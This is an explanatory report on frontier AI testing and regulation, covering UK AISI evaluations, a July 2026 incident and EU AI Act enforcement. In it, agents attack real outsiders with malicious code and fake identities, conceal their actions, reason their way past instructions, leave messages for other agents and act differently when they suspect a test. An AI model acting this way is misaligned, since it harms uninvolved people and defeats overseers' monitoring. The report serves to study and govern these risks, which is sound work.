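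Safeguard tests measure how easily someone could use the abilities found in the earlier tests. AISI's testers turn the protections back on and look for ways around them. Anthropic gave them early versions of its safeguards and data about its classifiers, which let them look for weak points much faster than an outsider could.

AISI then tells the developer what it found. Anthropic used these findings to change its defences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. If testers find such flaws only after launch, people may already be exploiting them.

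AISI also tests alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developer and users intend. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. In a later round, AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts. Mythos Preview actively did so in 7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

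### What Inspect does

AISI gives away Inspect, the software it wrote for running such tests. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets how the model may work on them and which tools it may use, and a "scorer" that marks the result. For the email assistant described earlier, the dataset would be the 200 messages with hidden instructions. The solver would let the assistant read and send mail in a fake inbox, and the scorer would check whether an invoice had gone to the wrong address.

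To test a rival developer's model in Inspect, the tester specifies a different model name and reruns the same tests. Inspect logs each run, including the model's messages and tool use, so a second team can check whether an apparent failure was real. Without shared software, each institute would have to build its own, and small differences between the versions could make scores impossible to compare.

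Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect. They think it could become the industry's standard tool and make it cheaper for new testing firms to start up. AISI has since added an Engineering Playbook, which it showed to the international network of testing institutes in Seoul in July 2026, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

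Inspect can run a model's commands inside a contained test environment, but the tester decides what that environment can access. AISI got one of these decisions badly wrong in the month of the Seoul meeting.

### The cyber test of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. The seven models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would.

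On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The staff running the evaluation found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed the records.

In ten of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort, so the number of runs shows how common the behaviour was better than the number of actions does.

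The agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. Another agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI conceded that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. It also stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox. That is true but not very reassuring, since the sandbox was already connected to the internet and the agents had no need to escape it.

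### How AISI explained it

AISI said the agents misbehaved because they were persistent, the task was hard, and nobody had told them not to use the internet against outsiders. It also cited a faulty prompt, which in some runs made the task look impossible to solve within the agent's scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the prompt doesn't explain every case.

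AISI also blamed itself, saying it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It relied on general security monitoring, which caught the traffic after the fact. In another cyber test AISI has described, a configuration error made the task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. That attempt did no damage but also set off a security alert.

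In the July case, AISI intentionally connected the models to the internet, and Axios reported that the models had no instruction to avoid it. In Anthropic's own four incidents, which came to light at about the same time, an evaluation partner had connected Claude to the internet by mistake, after telling it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic first responded to the July case by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what the unsanctioned actions revealed about the model's alignment.

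### The replays

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it believed they were, it needed clearer instructions, whereas a model that knowingly attacks real people needs different training. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore replayed the incident at AISI to see what difference better information would have made.

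An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They either let the model continue from the edited summary or asked it directly about the maintainer. Another AI model simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 per model.

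With about four of the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every trial, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 trials. Placing that instruction in a summary may have weakened it, since a user would normally put it in a prompt.

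Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would hurt a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

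Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file written for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers have one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although it really was 2026. Mythos 5 used more of these bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did.

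The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the maintainer was real and a model that reached the right answer had good arguments to use and little need for bad ones. The gap between what Mythos 5 answered and what it did is harder to dismiss. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks whether or not its reasoning was sound, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

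### A hundred new scenarios

One incident could be a fluke, so AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a clearly stated target, and measured how often models attacked someone else. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in the models' reasoning when they did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
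|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

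GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no workable way to attack. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. It may therefore have behaved differently than it would on the real internet.

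The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being tested. AISI's researchers do not rule out better training, but they cannot separate its effect from that of test awareness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

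The improvement was smaller in Anthropic's own simulations. Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's figure fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so both could be right. But a reader who saw only AISI's result would think that Anthropic had almost solved the problem, despite the 30% rate in Anthropic's own tests.

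### What changed in the test environments

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On October 1, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. The institute had made three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security.

Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI had promised finer network controls that could, for example, let an agent download a standard tool but not post messages on a public website. New real-time monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task. AISI also reassessed how it designs evaluations, after promising to check that each task can be solved by the intended route and to assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions.

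The new controls make tests safer but possibly less informative. Testers can't observe what a model would do on the internet if it has no access, and an agent may recognise a heavily restricted network as a test. AISI wants to keep tests as realistic as it safely can. After July, it is hard to justify putting people who never agreed to take part at risk for a more realistic score.

Live monitoring can fail when an agent has talked itself into believing that its victim is simulated. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and reasoning, and in this case the reasoning will look innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues note Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors, which checks records after a run, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident for this reason. Network controls avoid this problem because they block a connection whatever the agent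 believes.

No statute required AISI or Anthropic to disclose the full transcripts, but they let a few researchers on both sides study them. AISI is also sharing them with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for review.

### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was being evaluated, and it may have mentioned the idea once and moved on. The comparable figure for Mythos 5 was the 2% in the hacking scenarios, although that was a different test.

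If a tester runs a model 300 times and sees no misconduct, the true rate of misconduct is probably below 1%, provided the runs are independent and typical of real use. But if the model visibly suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 12 runs were free of visible suspicion, and seeing no misconduct in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. The other 288 runs still provide some evidence, but nobody knows how much.

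A model that suspects it is being tested can look worse or better than it is. It may do things it would never do to real people because it thinks its surroundings are fake, or behave better than usual because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. O'Brien adds in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A government that relied on such a test could mistake a dangerous model for a weak one.

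Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments that suggest a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The model did more covert harm when researchers reduced this awareness and less when they increased it. Testers also can't rely on a model to write down its suspicions. The forum review *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Mythos behaved as if it knew about the test but left no trace of this in its written reasoning. The review compares the problem to the observer effect in science, where measuring something changes it, and argues that testers have no settled method for handling it.

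Several replies defend testing, though not all defend the same kind of test. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that bad behaviour remains important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 said that real people were part of a simulation. The researchers also cite OpenAI's finding that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where they were doing actual work. A developer therefore can't dismiss a failed test because the model thought it was in a simulation.

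This reply holds only for failed tests, which still warn of danger. A pass gives much less reassurance than it used to if the model suspects it is being tested. This is a problem for any law that makes release depend on passing a test, because such a law would rely most on the less reliable result.

Capability and safeguard tests are more reliable. A model that breaks into an expert-level practice system can do so whether or not it detected the test, and a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions shows that the safeguards can be bypassed. Only a low score is open to doubt, and testers can partly address that by training or prompting the model to perform as well as it can.

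Apollo Research (2026), a British company that evaluates models for deception, wants outside testers to have access to a model's internal workings when they test its conduct. They could then look for unexpressed awareness of being tested, or dampen that awareness during a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Testers of Mythos Preview have already used a method of this kind. The method is promising, but dampening one internal signal may change other things too. It also requires much more access than an ordinary connection to the model provides, and AISI can request that access from the developer but not demand it.

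### Whether AISI should have a statute

A parliamentary committee called in September 2026 for a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That month, AISI did not test several important models before launch, first because a developer declined and then because a foreign government asked for a delay, which is a good reason to pass such a bill. A law could give AISI a right to test models before they go on sale in Britain, and could specify the kind of access that behavioural tests now need.

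Such a law would not have fully solved September's problems. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty that applied to products on sale in Britain would not have covered it. Parliament could fix this by applying the duty to the underlying model, which Mythos 5.1 shares with the generally available Fable 5.1. The White House's request is harder to address, because a company that faced a British duty and an American request could comply with both by making British customers wait longer for the product.

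Requiring companies by law to give access might also reduce what they volunteer. Anthropic has shared unfinished safeguards and internal security information, but under a statute its lawyers might advise it to hand over only what the law listed. This concern was more persuasive before September. Parliament could also make basic access compulsory and leave the rest to negotiation, which would protect AISI against a complete refusal.

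The July incident is another argument for legislation, though it concerns the tester more than the companies. AISI ran agents on the open internet with their cyber safeguards off, and afterwards decided for itself what to disclose and when to resume. It seems to have decided well, and its reports are unusually frank. A statute could require any public tester to report such incidents and submit to an outside review, so that handling them properly would not depend on who runs the institute.

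Prime Minister Andy Burnham would rather start with international principles. In a speech at the United Nations on September 22, the day the American companies launched the models that AISI had not tested, he committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. On November 30, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

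Burnham has a reasonable case, since the leading developers are American and Chinese and a British law reaches them only through the British market. If the United States agreed that allied institutes should test models before release, AISI would gain more than Parliament could give it. But in September the US government asked companies to keep models from AISI, and principles would not oblige anyone to hand over a model. Britain could still seek a wider agreement if it passed a short Act on access, and the Act would give AISI something to rely on if the talks took years.

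Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private testers, with Inspect as the common tool and the national accreditation service certifying firms that meet AISI's requirements. They also want it to do more research on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents. AISI could do much of this without a statute, although they accept that helping to build an industry would need a political decision to widen its remit. Certified private firms would also need access to the models.

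## The EU law that makes developers test their models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, unlike AISI, has had the legal power to demand access to those models and fine developers that refuse. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The Act gives little detail on how to test, so most of the practical rules come from a voluntary code.

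### Which models carry systemic risk

The testing duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The word "specific" narrows the definition a lot. For example, a new model's ability to write convincing spam is not a systemic risk if weak models can already do it, but an unprecedented ability to break into power companies' networks probably is.

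Most models enter the category because Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in it. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Act's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists criteria that include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data, so a small model trained on a large model's answers might qualify despite using little compute.

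The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers (the Act's word for companies that put a model on the market) would have these duties. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or make it quick to contest. The Act's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still had the 10^25 threshold. If it stays there, the Commission's staff will spend time on unremarkable models and have less for the most dangerous ones.

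The European Commission also applies the duties to open-source models with systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

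The testing duty is a single sentence that requires providers to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The article does not list attacks to try, set a minimum number of testers or specify a score that would keep a model off the market. Recital 114 adds that evaluation should happen "in particular" before a model first goes on the market, but recitals help courts interpret a law and create no duties of their own.

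The Act also doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release, unlike the MONITOR Act proposed in the US Senate. A provider decides for itself whether its testing is good enough, and the Commission can disagree later.

### From one sentence to a procedure

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the steps that the law leaves out. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months and several rounds of comments, and published the code in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* deals only with Article 55. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely.

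Suppose a Californian company is planning a model called Heron, which will take 4 × 10^25 operations to train. The Act gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that Heron will pass the threshold. Under the Code, it must finish its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies the Commission on March 2, the framework is due by March 30. If it also wants to release Heron on April 6, the framework is due by March 23 instead.

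The framework sets out risk tiers and the protections required at each tier. For hacking, the company might define a lower tier as a model that helps a trained attacker work faster, and a higher tier as one that can carry out a whole intrusion alone. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Safety rules don't usually make a company write down how soon it expects its product to become more dangerous.

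Testing starts during training. The company chooses trigger points for lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks. It might run them after every 10^25 operations, which would mean four rounds for Heron. If Heron solves far more hacking exercises in the third round than anyone expected, the company should widen its assessment then instead of waiting for the finished model. This partly addresses the problem Representative Jacobs raised about models escaping during development.

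Before release, the company carries out a full assessment. It identifies Heron's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable under its own criteria. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the assessment. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms at issue, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

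The Code also covers how hard testers must try to draw out a model's capabilities, which engineers call elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring testers to use at least state-of-the-art methods and match what likely misusers could do. If a criminal gang would give Heron professional hacking tools and let it run for two days, a 20-minute test without tools is inadequate. Testers may need to fine-tune the model or give it more computing time, because a tight limit can make a capable model look weak, as AISI's experience with token limits showed.

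Developers must also minimise deception by the model during the test. The requirement is sensible, but nobody yet knows how to meet it fully, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

### Outside evaluators and their access

The Act lets a company rely on its own testers, but the Code also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. The company can skip outside evaluators if it has shown that Heron is as safe as a comparable model already proven safe, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

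The second exception could become a loophole, since few organisations can test models for biological weapons risks, and a company that starts looking for one late will probably find them busy. The Commission can at least ask the company when it started looking and whom it approached.

Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while working) and the version with the fewest safety protections. Apollo Research wants similar access to detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. Companies that sign the Code promise adequate access to the evaluators they hire, whereas AISI can only ask companies for such access.

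People can still disagree about what counts as "adequate". In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) criticise the Code for calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They report that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time, and they propose three defined levels of access.

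### What the company reports

The company describes its assessment and protections in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also publish a summary of the report. AI Frontiers considers this a significant improvement because several companies had released no safety framework, and many left safety evaluations out of their public documents.

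After release, the company keeps monitoring Heron and reports serious incidents. The July 2025 version of the Code sets reporting deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, so the company's lawyers have one less reason to delay it.

Companies can base their frameworks on a free template from METR (2025), which follows the Code and gives example language for each part, from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. A template saves small developers money, but a company could copy it without changing how it tests its models.

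### Who signed and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Commission text quoted by AI for Less Suffering, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. The AI Office chairs a taskforce for the signatories to help them apply the Code consistently.

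Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories either.

Article 55 still binds companies that refuse to sign the Code. They have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that these companies compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. A non-signatory might therefore do most of the Code's paperwork anyway, and it mainly gains the freedom to argue that a different test is just as good.

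A company that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. But signing doesn't prove compliance. Article 55 gives a "presumption of conformity" only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories get it. Signing will not help a company much if it promises outside testing and then skips it.

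### The Commission's powers

Under Article 88 of the Act, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office. National regulators can ask the Commission to act.

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | The request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts | The AI Office must first consult the board of member states |
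| 93 | Request safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine a provider | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and gets a hearing first |

The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 to check a developer's compliance only if the information it got under Article 91 was insufficient. It can go straight to an evaluation if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine, whereas Anthropic could decline to give AISI Mythos 5.1 before launch without legal penalty.

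Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but oddly does not mention Article 55. The Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the article attaches no such condition to a recall. A court might well infer one, because a recall is far more drastic than a new safeguard and EU measures have to be proportionate.

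During talks with the AI Office, a developer can also offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with more than €500 million in turnover. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, which makes an appeal slightly risky.

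### The first four months of enforcement

In the year before August 2026, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff talked with companies about their practices. It still prefers these talks and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

The office started using those powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, found them more complicated than that. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than thirty recipients and two sets of questions, one on safety and the other on copyright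 and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The Commission took a sterner tone in September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

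By mid-October, Virkkunen had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those questioned. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, states that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's unauthorised access to three organisations, and covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

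Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model's escape from a test environment. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. Reading the exclusion broadly would leave that phrase with little effect, so the Commission seems to have the better argument that the Act applies, at least once the model reaches the market.

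No Article 92 evaluation, formal request for safety measures or fine appears to have become public by early December. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, which the groups evidently did not take for granted.

### Harmonised standards and why they are late

The Code is meant to be temporary. Article 55 lets providers rely on it until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) is published. If such a standard required 20 days of red-teaming for hacking, a company that did the 20 days would be legally presumed to have tested enough.

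Developers of frontier models don't have such a standard yet. The Commission's first request for AI standards, in 2023, covered "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their April 2025 deadline for writing them.

The standards committees had a hard job, partly because they began work before the EU had agreed the final text of the Act. They rely on experts whose employers lend their time, and national standards bodies comment and vote on drafts. The subject also makes agreement harder. A ladder standard can specify the load each rung must bear, but engineers have no comparable figure for how fair a hiring program should be. A standard for red-teaming frontier models would face the same problem, and the best attacks may change before the committee votes, which has also been a problem for NIST.

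### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU postponed part of the Act because the standards were missing. The Commission had found "implementation challenges" in its 2025 consultations, and that November it proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal tied the delay for high-risk systems to whether standards were ready. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published on July 24, 2026, nine days before the main high-risk duties would have started. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

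| Rules | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including Article 55 | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

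Because of the delay, a company that sells a hiring program built on a frontier model has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, while the developer of the underlying model already has to test it. An employer will not learn much about the hiring program from the developer's tests, because they check whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, not whether it treats older applicants unfairly.

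### Is the law too vague?

Critics have much evidence to cite. The Commission has published a legal study of just one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the terms "risk oversight", "risk ownership", "risk support and monitoring" and "risk assurance", and adds a checklist. It came out in October 2026, more than a year after the Code, and a company trying to comply in good faith could reasonably have wanted it sooner.

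Industry has also objected that parts of the Code are too specific. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a comment in the German parliament's lobby register on an earlier draft, argued that giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access went far beyond current norms. It also called for removing six-monthly reports, which it said would divert safety engineers into redundant paperwork.

The drafters defend the Code's flexible wording because methods change quickly, and they included an instruction that companies interpret it according to its purpose. Their defence works well for test methods, since a list of attacks from July 2025 would be nearly useless now. It works less well for the most important decision, whether to release a model, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could get identical test results and only one of them hold its model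 back. California's law has the same weakness, but the Commission can challenge a company's criteria, and its first few challenges would probably clarify the rules more than further guidance would.

### Is enforcement too slow and too weak?

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained that Europe had responded to the first autonomous intrusion with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, said that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that he wanted the AI Office to be more active. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice followed the post.

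A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The complaint about silence was fair in July but looks weaker now, because the office could not compel answers until August 2 and sent formal requests three weeks later. Investigations also normally start with written questions, and a court would probably overturn a recall based on a blog post. The criticism will become much stronger if the office receives answers and then takes no action.

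Enforcement may depend on staffing. The Code's drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They complained that AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, recruits better because it pays more and hires faster. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has some outside help from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whom the Commission appointed as its lead scientific adviser, and from the Commission's 60-member scientific panel. But the panel held its first meeting only around the time enforcement began.

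### Can Brussels enforce the Act against American companies?

According to Schwab and colleagues, the analyst Anton Leicht objects on political grounds. He thinks enforcement against frontier developers is fragile because the US government treats control of its AI industry as strategically essential. He would rather see countries without a frontier developer govern how people use AI.

Supporters of the Act rely on the size of the European market to spread its rules beyond Europe. Iradukunda, also cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that signatories will follow the Code worldwide because its safety measures apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market costs too much. Christoph is more doubtful, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Each argument seems right about a different part of the Code.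 If a company red-teams Heron for Europe, the testing also covers the model it sells elsewhere, but the company can still choose to publish the results only where the law requires it.

Neither argument helps if a company keeps its model out of Europe. The White House could ask developers to withhold new models from the AI Office, as it did with AISI in September. A developer that had already released its model in Europe would have to choose between annoying its own government and risking a fine of 3% of turnover. A developer that had not yet released its model there could delay the launch. When reporters asked in September which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to comment.

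## Regulatory sandboxes in the EU and elsewhere

The EU AI Act also requires every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox or join another country's, so that companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Companies choose whether to apply. Spain ran the first sandbox with 12 systems, 11 of which finished in June 2026. A month later, the EU gave the other countries an extra year to comply.

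Several schemes outside the EU go further than the EU's sandboxes by suspending some of the rules during the test. Both kinds of sandbox cover products such as hiring software and medical assistants, and do little to assess whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

### From application to exit report

A start-up in Lisbon that has written a program to rank job applicants might apply to a sandbox because it doesn't know how much testing is enough. The AI Act treats such programs as high-risk, so the company will have to manage risks, control data quality and let a human oversee the results. It will normally check its own compliance, and no authority has to approve the program before it goes on sale.

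The European Commission's *Article 58* requires authorities to select sandbox applicants by transparent and fair criteria and to tell them the decision within three months. Access is free for small firms, apart from exceptional costs.

The start-up and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. Article 57 (reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*) requires the plan to include appropriate safeguards and a time limit. During the test, the authority explains what the law requires, helps identify risks and checks whether the firm's fixes work. If the program keeps ranking women below equally qualified men and nobody can correct it, the authority can suspend the test or remove the firm from the sandbox.

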